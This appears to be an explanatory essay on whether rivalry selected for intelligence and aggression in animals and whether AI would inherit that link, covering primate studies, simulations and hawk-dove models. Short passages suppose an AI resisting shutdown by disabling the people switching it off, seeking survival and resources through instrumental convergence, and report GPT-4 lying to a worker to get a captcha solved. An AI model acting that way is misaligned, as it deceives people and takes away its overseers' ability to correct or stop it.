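# Whether competition and intelligence drive aggression, and whether artificial intelligence would show the same pattern

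## What is the claim, and what do its words mean?

The belief that intelligent machines would turn on people rests largely on human history. Humans, the most intelligent animals known, have driven other species to extinction or bred them for food, and well-armed societies have repeatedly conquered, enslaved or killed weaker ones. If intelligence caused humans to act this way, a more intelligent machine might treat its makers the same way.

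Public figures still argue this way. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said evolution had shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". He added that AI agents can acquire the will to survive, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Another version of the argument compares people with gorillas, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent relative. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this comparison is imperfect because natural selection shaped both gorillas and humans but not AI.

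That catch is the core of the standard reply, which traces human competitiveness to human evolution, not to intelligence itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this reply in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from one of his books. He thinks the inference confuses being clever with wanting something. In humans, reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection produced both. He argues that a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to cook themselves for people to eat. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that intelligence helped violent primates rise in their groups, much as horns help other animals, but that neither creates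 the wish to dominate.

In a 2015 BBC interview, *Intelligent Machines*, LeCun said the fear arises because people struggle to picture an intelligent entity without human drives, since humans are the only example they know. Scholars may have the same difficulty. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival) and found that many describe AI in human terms and cast it as a rival to people.

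Written out in full, the inference looks like this:

1. Competition between members of the same species selected for intelligence.
2. The same competition selected for aggression.
3. Intelligence and aggression are therefore linked, and do not occur together in humans by accident.
4. The link holds for any intelligence, whatever its origin.
5. Sufficiently intelligent machines will therefore be aggressive.

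Biologists can test the first three steps. Pinker and LeCun dispute the fourth. They accept that evolution gave humans their drive to dominate, but deny that this implies anything about a mind with a different origin.

The word "linked" could mean several things. If competition produces both intelligence and aggression, and neither causes the other, then engineers could build an intelligent machine that isn't aggressive, as long as nothing like that competition shaped it. If intelligence itself leads to aggression, for example because a good planner notices that force often works, then the machine's origin would make no difference. It is also possible that intelligence only makes aggression more effective when it occurs, without making it more likely, which is roughly what the comparison with horns suggests.

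### Intelligence, competition, aggression and dominance

In Popular Science, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use new means to reach a goal. LeCun and Zador, in Scientific American, define it as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. A commuter who finds the bridge closed and works out another way home shows intelligence in both senses. Under either definition the goal can be anything, so it doesn't follow by definition that an intelligent machine wants power. Whether intelligent systems tend to end up with certain wants in practice is a separate question. Pinker also regards intelligence as a collection of skills for particular domains rather than a single quantity. If he is right, "more intelligent" is a rather imprecise term for both animals and machines.

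Competition is rivalry for something in short supply. Two applicants for one job compete, even if they never meet. Social competition is rivalry between members of the same species, as individuals or as groups, for mates, food, territory or rank. A psychology textbook from Macmillan treats social competition as the foundation of aggression, but notes that other members of the species are also potential helpers, since two animals can do many tasks better than one.

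Aggression is behaviour intended or adapted to harm, threaten or drive off another individual. A dog that growls when another dog comes near its bowl is aggressive, even if it doesn't bite. Psychologists usually emphasise intention. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior* gives the example of a surgeon, whose cutting isn't aggressive because it is meant to help the patient. The definition includes "or adapted" to cover wasps and other animals whose intentions nobody can read, as well as machines, since people dispute whether machines have intentions. A machine's behaviour counts as aggressive if training or selection favoured it because it hurt, frightened or displaced someone. The Macmillan textbook limits aggression to members of the same species, which is sensible in zoology but would exclude a machine's attack on a person by definition.

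Researchers commonly divide aggression by its motive. Reactive aggression is an immediate, emotional attack in response to a threat or provocation. Proactive aggression is a planned attack made for a gain, often at low risk to the attacker. *The Short-Term Influence of Sibling Proactive and Reactive Aggression* gives childhood examples of both, in which one child strikes back after being teased and another uses force to dominate other children. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham treats the two as distinct, each with its own neurobiology. *Maladaptive Aggression*, however, describes them as partly overlapping. For example, a man who slashes his neighbour's tyres on Friday because the neighbour insulted him on Monday was provoked and also planned his attack. Fears about machines mostly concern proactive aggression.

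Dominance is priority over others in access to resources, won or kept by force, threat or alliance. In a house with two cats, the cat that always eats first while the other waits is dominant, even if it hasn't fought for months. Wrangham describes how a male chimpanzee, gorilla or savanna baboon becomes alpha by defeating the other males one on one, while a bonobo male usually owes his rank to his mother's support. Human leaders depend on coalitions, and among mobile hunter-gatherers a coalition of the majority prevents anyone from becoming an alpha. Dominance therefore does not require a strong body, so the lack of one does not rule out dominance by a computer program.

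Competition can occur without aggression. Two seedlings in one pot compete for light, and the taller may shade the shorter to death by growing towards the light, without attacking it. Harm can also occur without aggression. A builder who digs foundations through an anthill kills thousands of ants, perhaps without knowing they were there. In Popular Science, Pinker dismisses as far-fetched a machine version of this case, in which an AI tasked with maintaining the water level behind a dam floods a town because nothing in its goal concerns the people who live there.

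If the builder instead poisons the ants to keep them out of the new kitchen, harming them is his means of getting what he wants, so the act is proactive aggression, however calm he feels. A machine that disabled the people who were about to switch it off would also be committing proactive aggression. The flooding of the town would not count, because that harm is a side effect, though the residents would suffer all the same.

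### Natural selection

Natural selection is the spread of heritable variants that leave more copies of themselves than their rivals do. It requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit those differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring individuals leave.

Selection can spread aggression quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one mouse in ten is quick to fight, that young mice take after their parents, and that fighters leave three surviving young for every two that other mice leave. The fighters' share of the population rises from 10% to about 14% in the next generation, 20% in the one after that, and more than 85% after ten generations. Selection would not make the population more aggressive if every mouse fought equally readily, if temper did not pass from parent to young, or if fighters left no more surviving young than the rest.

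These conditions do not include fighting. If the mice that fought lost more young through wounds than they gained by winning, natural selection would make the mice milder with each generation. Pinker calls natural selection an inherently competitive process, and he is right in the sense that the two seedlings compete, but that kind of competition does not entail aggression. The conditions also do not include genes or bodies, so in principle software could meet them.

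### How engineers train AI systems

A language model is an AI system that engineers train to predict text, mostly text that people wrote, and then train further to be useful. It is a kind of artificial neural network, a very large set of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. The results depend on adjustable numbers that represent the strengths of connections between simulated nerve cells. In the BBC interview, LeCun explained that engineers teach such a network to recognise objects in pictures by showing it thousands of examples and adjusting the connections after each mistake so that it does better the next time.

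With text, the task is to predict the next word or piece of a word. The network receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. A program then compares the prediction with the word the writer used and changes the network's numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After an enormous number of corrections, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage, such as a recipe or a threatening letter.

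Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. In some of this training, the model again learns by imitation, from sample answers that show how an assistant should respond. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. A program that learns a video game this way may start by pressing buttons at random and end by repeating whatever earned points. For a language model, an action may be a whole answer or one step in a longer task, such as running code. The score may come from human raters, another model or an automatic test. Engineers also use reinforcement learning to make agents, which are systems that choose actions over time in pursuit of a goal. Engineers decide what earns a reward, but they do not always foresee what the system will do to get it.

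Like natural selection, training preserves what works. But training corrects a single system, while natural selection changes a population because some members are copied more than others.

### Five ways in which a machine could come to act aggressively

LeCun told the BBC that there is no reason to build robots with human drives. More recently, Futurism reported, he wrote that evolution hardwired people for dominance or submission and that AI assistants will have hardwired drives of their own. These remarks suggest that a machine will be aggressive only if someone builds aggression in. The meaning of "builds in" depends on how the aggression would arise, because engineers do not write a language model's tendencies into it line by line. They choose texts, tasks and rewards, and the tendencies result from training.

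1. By design. Someone wants a weapon and makes one. LeCun and Zador consider it almost certain that people will use AI in this way, and even in their worst case, a world war between robot armies, the robots remain under human command. "Built in" has its everyday meaning here: a person chose the aggressive behaviour, and without that choice the machine would not have it.

2. As a means to another goal. A machine with a harmless task might attack whoever stood in its way. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out for itself that it must survive to do its job. Its makers would have built in the job and the ability to plan, and no hostility at all.

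3. From human writing. The texts that train a language model include threats, feuds, war memoirs and stories about robot uprisings, and the model may continue such a scene when it meets the beginning of one. Quanta Magazine explains a well-known lie in this way. During a test, the language model GPT-4 told a hired worker that it needed help with a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, because it had a vision impairment. Complaints by visually impaired people about captchas are common online, so the excuse was a statistically likely one. What the makers build in, on this route, is a library that no one of them could read through.

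4. From training against rivals. When only the winner of a contest earns the reward, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever wins, and in some contests attacking wins. The designers build in a scoring rule and a set of possible moves. They may discover only afterwards that the two together made attack the best policy.

5. From selection among systems. If AI systems differ, pass their differences on to copies and spread at different rates, the conditions for natural selection hold for them too. Under controlled breeding, people decide which systems to copy and by what criteria, and those criteria are what they build in. Under blind selection, systems spread by their own success at copying themselves or being copied, and nobody chooses the criteria. Aggression could then become common without anyone having built it in, in any sense of the phrase.

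## Did rivalry within species make animals intelligent?

The argument from human history that machines will be hostile begins with the claim that competition between members of the same species selected for intelligence in animals. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Natural selection would have shrunk an organ that uses so much energy unless it led to more surviving offspring. Large brains may have helped animals compete with rivals, but they may also have helped them find food that was hard to get, work with partners or learn from elders.

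### The social intelligence hypothesis and its versions

In 1966 the primatologist Alison Jolly described the social life of wild lemurs in Madagascar. The lemurs lived in groups much as monkeys do, but they were poor at the object puzzles that monkeys can solve. Jolly concluded that complex social life came first in primate evolution, and that cleverness with objects evolved within it. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey generalized the argument in 1976. He thought that wild apes had few practical problems hard enough to need their intellect, and that the hard problems came from other apes. He compared social life to chess, in which a player has to plan against an opponent who is also planning.

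The social intelligence hypothesis holds that the demands of living with others of one's species drove the evolution of intelligence. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten gave it another name in 1988, when they edited a book called *Machiavellian Intelligence*. They had watched a young baboon scream, as if attacked, beside an adult who had just dug up something edible. The young baboon's mother chased the adult away, and he ate the food. Biologists call this tactical deception. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2017) explains that it became the hallmark of the Machiavellian version of the hypothesis. Primate species that deceive more often tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain.

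Dunbar and Shultz nevertheless reject deception as the main cause. They question why any animal would live in a close group if that meant being robbed and tricked. Grazing animals in herds on rich pasture also have plenty of companions to exploit, but they show neither the scheming nor the large brains. Dunbar and Shultz suspect that scheming results from living in large groups and would break those groups up if left unchecked. Their own explanation, the social brain hypothesis, is that primates need large brains to keep a bonded group together, largely as a defence against outside threats. Competition still matters in this account because it strains the group, and members have to manage that strain.

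Other versions put even more weight on cooperation. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* contrasts the Machiavellian view, in which animals gain by making others less certain of what is going on, with the Vygotskian view (after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky), in which they gain by understanding each other well enough to reach a joint goal. For birds, a third possible explanation is the need to coordinate with one partner over many years. The primatologist Frans de Waal complained that the word "Machiavellian" leaves out the intelligence needed to make peace. In a passage quoted in The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli*, he mentions a male chimpanzee waiting for the right moment to reconcile with a rival.

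Brain size could correlate with social life because animals needed intelligence to deceive others, work with them, or hold a quarrelsome group together. Evidence for the social intelligence hypothesis is therefore not necessarily evidence that rivalry made animals intelligent.

### Humans as their own rivals

The version that bears most directly on fears about machines concerns humans alone. The zoologist Richard Alexander, in *The Search for an Evolutionary Philosophy of Man*, lists what Darwin called the hostile forces of nature: predators, parasites, diseases, food shortages and climate. He later argued that our ancestors had mastered these forces to such a degree that other humans became the main one. Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed the idea in 2005 under the name of ecological dominance. The argument runs as follows:

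1. Tools, fire and group defence reduce the number of people who die from predators, hunger and cold.
2. Differences in how many children people leave then depend more on their dealings with other people, such as who finds a mate, who has allies and whose group keeps the valley.
3. People who plan further ahead, deceive better or hold alliances together do well in these dealings. If their children inherit some of the ability, the average rises.
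4. A higher average means that everyone now has cleverer rivals. A trick that worked two generations ago fools nobody, so selection again favours whoever is a step ahead.
5. This continues until a still larger brain would cost more, in food or in dangerous births, than the advantage over rivals is worth.

The fourth step makes the process a runaway. Opponents become harder to beat as they improve, whereas a river doesn't become harder to cross as people get better at crossing it. Other primates also have rivals, so the theory must explain why the runaway happened only in humans. One suggestion, reported in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (Baimel, Juda and colleagues, 2021), is that human groups became dangerous to each other in the way predators are.

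In these steps, the winners could win by any means, including charm, lying or having more friends. If groups compete as well as individuals, one way to win is war, which Alexander names in his lecture as a behaviour that only our evolutionary history can explain. Biologists use other models, such as the hawk-dove game, to study whether fighting brings greater benefits than the alternatives.

### A simulated contest for mates

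Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, simulated the runaway process on a computer to see whether it could work and how fast. Each simulated population has 50 to 150 individuals, about the size of an early human group. Each individual inherits a learning ability, which governs how easily it picks up new strategies, and a cerebral capacity, which governs how many it can store. Both traits start at zero, and the higher either is, the less likely a child is to survive.

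Males occasionally invent strategies for outdoing other males, and other males may learn them. Each strategy has a value, and a male's strength *m* is the sum of the values of all the strategies he knows. When two males meet, the first wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(m₁ − m₂)))

where γ sets how much a difference in strength matters. Equal males each win half the time. With γ at 0.5, a male who is ahead by 2 wins about 73% of the time. Males who win more contests father more children. In different runs, a male who won all his contests had the equivalent of 5, 10 or 20 mates.

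In Gavrilets and Vose's model, learning ability and memory barely change for thousands of generations. Each is useless without the other, so a mutation that raises only one is purely a disadvantage. One trait must persist by chance until a mutation supplies the other, and a strategy worth learning must also exist. Both traits then increase rapidly together, in what Gavrilets and Vose call a cognitive explosion. With realistic settings, it began after 5,000 to 25,000 generations and produced substantial abilities within another 5,000 to 10,000. Their overall estimate is 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years at 25 years per generation.

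The number of mates the top male received affected cerebral capacity, though less than one might guess. In one set of runs, reducing that number from 20 to 5 lowered average capacity from 57 to 47.5, out of a maximum of 64.

The simulation is good evidence that the runaway is possible but no evidence that it happened, because Gavrilets and Vose assumed from the start that contests between males decided who bred. They describe their aim as testing the logic of the argument, not proving it. The simulation also doesn't predict how big a human brain should be, since cerebral capacity typically rose until it reached the maximum the program allowed.

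It is also unclear whether rivalry itself causes the increase in intelligence. The males in the simulation become clever by learning strategies from each other, so both Baimel and colleagues and *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* treat it as a model of culture as much as of scheming. According to *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, almost any learned skill could drive a similar process, provided that it is mentally demanding, has to be copied accurately and helps its owner to reproduce. Learning a better way to dig up roots, for example, might have the same effect as learning a better way to humiliate a rival.

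### Evolving networks that cooperate and cheat

A different kind of simulation leaves open whether intelligence pays. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, had small artificial neural networks play one of two games against each other, over many rounds. In each round both players choose whether to cooperate or to defect, meaning to withhold their help. The points depend on both choices:

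| A player's points when… | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| both defect | 2 | 1 |
| it defects and the other cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| it cooperates and the other defects | 1 | 2 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. Each wants the other to shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck.

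The simplest networks always cooperated or always defected. Mutations could add up to ten nodes for processing the results of the last round and up to ten more for remembering earlier rounds. McNally and colleagues used the number of nodes as a measure of intelligence and subtracted points for each node, since real brains use a lot of energy. Each population had 50 networks. Every network played all the others, and the more successful ones left more offspring. The researchers ran each game ten times, for 50,000 generations per run.

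Selection for larger networks was strongest while cooperation was spreading from a low level. When everyone defects, the best choice is always to defect, so extra intelligence doesn't help. When only some players cooperate, a player does better by telling them apart and helping only those who help back. That requires memory, which also made more elaborate cheating possible. Some networks cooperated at first to encourage others to cooperate, then defected. Others responded by forgiving one defection but not several, or by permanently refusing to cooperate with a player who always defected. Each new strategy favored networks complex enough to counter it.

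Intelligence did not consistently raise or lower cooperation in the populations. More intelligent populations cooperated somewhat less on average in the prisoner's dilemma (a rank correlation of −0.23) and about as much in the snowdrift game, but they reached greater extremes of cooperation in both. The high levels did not last, because unconditional cooperators multiplied once cheats were rare, and cheats then multiplied by exploiting them.

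No network in this model can attack another. The worst it can do is refuse to help, yet the arms race still happens. Rivalry can therefore select for intelligence without aggression, at least in a model this simple. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) links deceit to cooperation itself, which makes deceit harder to leave out than aggression.

### An energy budget for the human brain

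Neither simulation predicts a brain in kilograms. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a model that does. It follows a female from birth and divides her body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. At each age she has a limited amount of energy with which to grow and maintain all three, and the model uses measured figures for what brain tissue costs. Her brain gives her skills, and she uses the skills to get more energy by meeting four kinds of challenge:

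- ecological, such as foraging alone;
- cooperative, in which she and a partner work against nature;
- competitive between individuals, in which she uses her skills against another female's;
- competitive between groups, in which two females compete with two others.

González-Forero and Gardner varied the mixture of challenges to find the one that produced bodies and brains of human size. The best match had about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative challenges, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, compared with an observed 1.31 kg.

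These percentages are shares of the challenges that a female faces, not measures of how much each type of challenge contributed to her brain size. In the best match, only the ecological challenges made the brain larger. Cooperation made it smaller because a female could rely on a skilled partner instead of growing a larger brain herself. Competition between groups also made it smaller, probably because it too involves relying on a partner.

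Competition between individuals had more varied effects. Under some assumptions it enlarged the brain, but the resulting bodies were smaller than human ones. When it became moderately common, growth could collapse. A female surrounded by skilled competitors gained so little from improving her own skills that she did better to stop investing in her brain and reproduce early. This is a serious problem for the idea of a runaway arms race, because competition can lead individuals to stop investing in their brains.

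In the commentary *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) welcomed the method but listed some limits. Some predictions depend on details such as exactly how skill turns into reproductive success, the model leaves out culture, and it is unclear whether the results apply to other species. Culture may matter a great deal, because human-sized brains appeared in the model only when individuals kept benefiting from learning as their skills accumulated. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that this could happen if young people could learn from a large stock of other people's knowledge.

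The model also omits competition for mates, the rivalry that matters most to the Machiavellian explanation. All its individuals are female and compete over energy, whereas Gavrilets and Vose simulated males competing over mates. The energy model therefore can't represent a man who gained wives by outmanoeuvring his rivals or lost his life in a raid. Its results are evidence against competition for food as the cause of large brains, but much weaker evidence about the effects of competition for mates or killing.

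*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) later ran a new version of the model through evolutionary time, starting from brains and bodies roughly the size of those of australopithecines, early relatives of humans. The model reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage, although selection never acted directly on brain size. Selection favoured more of the ovarian follicles that determine fertility, and brains grew because the genes that gave females more follicles later in life also gave them larger brains. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) therefore describes the brain as a possible by-product. That term may suggest too much, because a brain in this model affects fertility only through energy, so a useful brain will always look like a by-product of selection for something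 else. The result on rivalry, that arms races still failed to produce stable brains of human size, depends less on wording.

### Brains, groups and diets across species

In the early 1990s the psychologist Robin Dunbar compared living primates and found that species with a relatively large neocortex live in larger groups. The finding became the main empirical support for the social brain hypothesis, and Dunbar and Shultz still call the relationship "remarkably robust" among primates. The relationship doesn't extend to other mammals or to birds, where species with unusually large brains tend to live in monogamous pairs.

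*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) challenged this with a study of more than 140 primate species. Species that ate fruit had larger brains than species that ate leaves, and measures of social life did not help predict brain size once the analysis accounted for body size and how closely the species were related. Fruit is harder to find than leaves because it ripens in different places at different times, and it contains more energy.

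Dunbar and Shultz think that arguments of this kind confuse what made a large brain useful with what made it possible. A richer diet can supply the energy for a large brain without being the reason it evolved, just as a higher salary may pay for a bigger house that a family needs because it has more children. They also cite analyses that found no relation between fruit-eating and brain size after accounting for group size, the reverse of what DeCasien and colleagues found. They do mention some direct evidence that foraging well is beneficial, from a study of only six female baboons in which those that ate a better diet as yearlings lived longer and had more offspring.

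Later studies have not re-established group size as the main predictor of brain size. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) tested social, ecological and life-history traits together. In primates, it found a consistent association between brain size and diet, and some support for sociality as well. In carnivores, the best predictor was the size of an animal's home range. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* modelled how brain size changed along the branches of the primate family tree. A switch to eating leaves reduced brain size by almost half over the whole history of the tree in one kind of mating system and by 36% in another, though with wide margins of error. Social life also mattered in this analysis, but doubling group size was associated with a brain 2.7% smaller, even though larger groups should mean more rivals to outwit.

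*Collective action and the collaborative brain*, however, reports that the skull capacity of fossil human ancestors is associated with climate and parasites, but far more strongly with population density. The link with density could support almost any social theory of intelligence, because denser populations have more rivals, more allies and more people to learn from.

*Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* finds that both social and ecological factors help explain differences in bird brain size. Group size may be the wrong measure, since a starling in a flock of thousands may need to know very little about any of the others. Some studies found that birds that forage in pairs or close-knit groups have larger brains than birds in big flocks, but another found no such effect. *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size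 to test hypotheses* explains that such measures may miss how much an animal needs to know about its companions, which is what the hypothesis is about.

All these studies share a weakness that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe, which is that a correlation between brain size and group size does not show what caused it. Large groups may have favoured large brains, or brains that grew for some other reason may have made larger groups possible. A third factor might also have caused both.

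### What brain size measures

Brain size is a rough stand-in for intelligence, since species with larger brains tend to have more neurons. Researchers measure it in several ways: the weight of the whole brain, the size of the neocortex, or the size of the brain relative to that expected for the animal's body. Relative size can mislead. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, competition often raised relative brain size while the brain itself shrank, because the body shrank even more. Someone who saw only the relative measure would conclude that competition had made the animals more intelligent.

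A single number doesn't capture what animals can do either. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that mental skills evolve separately, each in response to particular demands, so a species may excel at one task and fail at another. Domestic dogs follow a human's pointing finger to hidden food, which most apes don't do reliably. Some fish can work out that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C.

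Western scrub jays hide food, steal from the stores of other jays and take precautions against thieves. Rivalry explains the precautions very well, but it doesn't follow that rivalry made jays clever in general. If Pinker's view of intelligence as a collection of skills holds for animals, we would have to ask separately whether rivalry produced each skill.

### Fruit flies without rivals

Correlations and simulations leave the direction of cause uncertain, but with short-lived animals, biologists can remove competition and watch what evolves. In *Male cognitive performance declines in the absence of sexual selection* (2014), Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki did this with fruit flies for more than 100 generations. In some populations, they paired each male with a single female, so males had no rivals and neither sex could choose a mate. In others, males and females mixed and competed as usual.

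The researchers then put males with several females, only one of whom was willing to mate. Males from the competitive populations soon concentrated on her, while males from the monogamous populations kept courting females who rejected them. Both groups mated equally fast when the only female present was willing, so the monogamous males' difficulty was not simply physical weakness. The monogamous males were also worse at learning to avoid a smell paired with an unpleasant shaking. Females from the monogamous populations showed no such decline in learning.

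This is the most direct evidence that competition for mates can maintain at least some intelligence. But enforced monogamy removes the females' choice of mate as well as the males' rivals. The experiment also showed only that abilities declined without competition, not that competition keeps increasing them. And the males lost the ability to notice a rejection and move on, which isn't a fighting skill.

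A later experiment on seed beetles by Julian Baur and colleagues (2019) confirmed only part of this. Males from populations that had evolved with competition were better at finding mates than males from monogamous populations. But they did not learn faster, and females from the competitive populations were no better at finding seeds to lay their eggs on, so competition had not made the beetles more intelligent in general.

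### How much does rivalry explain?

The strongest case for rivalry is that opponents hide their intentions, which makes them harder to understand than partners, who want to be understood. The evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman makes this argument in Nautilus' *The Dark Side of Smart* (2020), noting that naked mole rats, ants and bees are among the most cooperative animals but aren't known for their intelligence. She adds that in evolutionary models competition promotes thinking about other minds more strongly than cooperation does, though she doesn't name the models.

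González-Forero and Gardner also point to naked mole rats, which have the smallest relative brain size among mole rats, and they agree that cooperation can make a large brain unnecessary. But they conclude that the challenge came from nature, not from opponents. McNally and colleagues would say that mole rats and ants are the wrong kind of cooperators, because close relatives can help each other unconditionally. Deciding which strangers to trust is much harder, and it combines cooperation and rivalry so closely that it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

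Learning from others is the most serious alternative to rivalry as an explanation for the runaway growth of human intelligence, because it also has a feedback loop. A larger stock of useful knowledge favours brains that are better at learning, and better learners add to the stock. Baimel and colleagues tried to find out which comes first in children, learning from others or outwitting rivals. They had 280 Canadian children, mostly aged three to six, watch two adults play a game. One adult divided four stickers between two baskets and the other chose a basket. The child then took over from the first adult and played against the same opponent.

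A schemer would use what the opponent had just revealed. For instance, if the opponent had always taken the basket with fewer stickers, the child could gain by dividing them unevenly. A copier would do whatever the adult had done, including the pointless tapping and shuffling of stickers beforehand. Over four rounds the children mostly copied, even when it left them with fewer stickers. Children who were better at understanding other minds copied more selectively, leaving out more of the pointless actions, but they did not exploit their opponents more. This goes against the idea that people understand each other chiefly in order to outwit each other. However, the experiment does not settle what drove evolution hundreds of thousands of years ago, and small children may learn the rules of a game before they learn to bend them.

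No one can yet reliably estimate how much rivalry contributed to animal intelligence. It probably explains particular skills, such as deceiving, detecting cheats and guarding food, better than it explains large brains in general. Across primates, the evidence for diet is more consistent, although some of it may reflect how animals get enough energy to support a large brain rather than why they need one. In humans, foraging and learning from others could account for much of the growth in brain size without an arms race, while the case for competition over mates rests mainly on a simulation that assumed it. The first step of the inference, that rivalry made animals intelligent, is therefore true only in a weak form. Rivalry was one source of intelligence among several, and much of that rivalry involved lying, bargaining and choosing allies, which an animal can do without attacking anyone.

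## When does competition favour fighting, and what does intelligence change?

The second step of the inference, that competition also selected for aggression, needs an argument, because some animals compete with restraint or with weapons poorly suited to killing. Natural selection might be expected to favour deadly weapons and a readiness to use them, since a male who wins a fight gets the mates or the territory. But in many species of snake, the males wrestle without biting. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously, but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes his side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

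Biologists used to explain such restraint by saying that it kept the species from destroying itself. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted that this explanation was enough, because natural selection mostly works through the success of individuals. They looked for ways restraint could benefit the animal that showed it.

### A simulated duel

Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests between two equally strong animals that take turns. At each turn an animal can fight harmlessly, fight dangerously or retreat. A dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, who must then give up. An animal gains 60 points for winning, loses 100 for a serious injury and loses 2 for a scratch. Animals that escape serious injury also gain up to 20 points for keeping the contest short.

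The simulation included five strategies. "Hawk" always fights dangerously. "Mouse" fights only harmlessly and runs as soon as its opponent makes a dangerous move. "Retaliator" fights harmlessly until its opponent makes a dangerous move, then makes one in return. "Bully" starts dangerously but backs down if its opponent resists. "Prober-Retaliator" behaves like Retaliator but occasionally tries a dangerous move to see how its opponent responds.

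A Hawk that met a Mouse averaged 80 points. But Hawks that met each other averaged −19.5, while a Mouse that met a Hawk averaged 19.5 by running away. Hawks averaged −18.1 against Retaliators, who averaged 29 against each other. Once most of the population were Retaliators, no other strategy could do better. Retaliator was therefore what Maynard Smith and Price called an evolutionarily stable strategy, but Hawk was not.

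The result depends on the assumed risks and payoffs. If a single dangerous move caused serious injury 90% of the time instead of 10%, striking first would be an advantage, and Hawk would be stable. Hawk would also be stable if retreating were as bad as a serious injury, as it might be for an animal that gets only one chance to mate.

### Hawks and doves

The hawk-dove game, a simpler model that Maynard Smith made famous, reduces the problem to two strategies and two numbers. Two animals want something worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and an injury costs C. A dove makes a show of fighting but retreats if the other attacks. Two doves share the prize. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning V or losing C, so on average each gets (V − C)/2. With V = 4 and C = 10, the payoffs are:

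| Payoff to | when it meets a hawk | when it meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −3 | 4 |
| a dove | 0 | 2 |

Let p be the share of hawks in the population. A hawk then earns −3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 7p, on average, and a dove earns 2(1 − p). The two payoffs are equal, at 1.2, when p is 0.4. If hawks are rarer than this, they earn more than doves and multiply. If they are more common, they meet each other too often and their share falls. The stable share is V/C, which is 40% here, and a prize of 8 would double it to 80%.

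Once V exceeds C, every animal fights. If an injury takes away only 3, two hawks average 0.5 each, more than the 0 a dove gets by giving way to a hawk. Being a hawk is the better choice against either opponent. Each animal therefore ends up averaging 0.5 per encounter, although each would average 2 if all were doves. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the animals harm each other instead of withholding help.

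Selection can therefore keep peaceful and aggressive animals side by side indefinitely. Baldauf, Engqvist and Weissing (2014), in *Diversifying evolution of competitiveness*, found something similar in a model where animals vary in how much they invest in competing. Highly competitive animals get better resources but make poorer use of them, like a male who grows huge antlers and wins a large territory but has little energy left to care for his young. When the best resources are only slightly better than the rest, two types coexist: one that doesn't invest in competition at all, and one that invests a considerable share of its energy, but less than the maximum.

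When much more is at stake, the two types no longer coexist. Competitiveness rises until it does the animals more harm than good, crashes to zero and starts to rise again. When Baldauf and colleagues also let female preferences evolve, females almost always came to prefer competitive males, even when caring males would have given them more offspring. In hard times the resulting arms race could drive the population extinct. The model concerns competitiveness, which need not involve fighting, and Franjo Weissing, who helped build it, warned against applying it directly to humans. But it is a second case in which competition doesn't push every animal towards the aggressive extreme.

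### Judging the opponent

Hawks and doves can't tell whether they are likely to win. Suppose that a third type, the assessor, can. It attacks when it is the stronger animal and behaves like a dove when it is the weaker. Suppose also that the stronger animal always wins a fight, and that each type is the stronger in half its encounters. With the same prize and the same cost of injury, the average payoffs are:

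| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove | against an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| a dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| an assessor | 2 | 3 | 2 |

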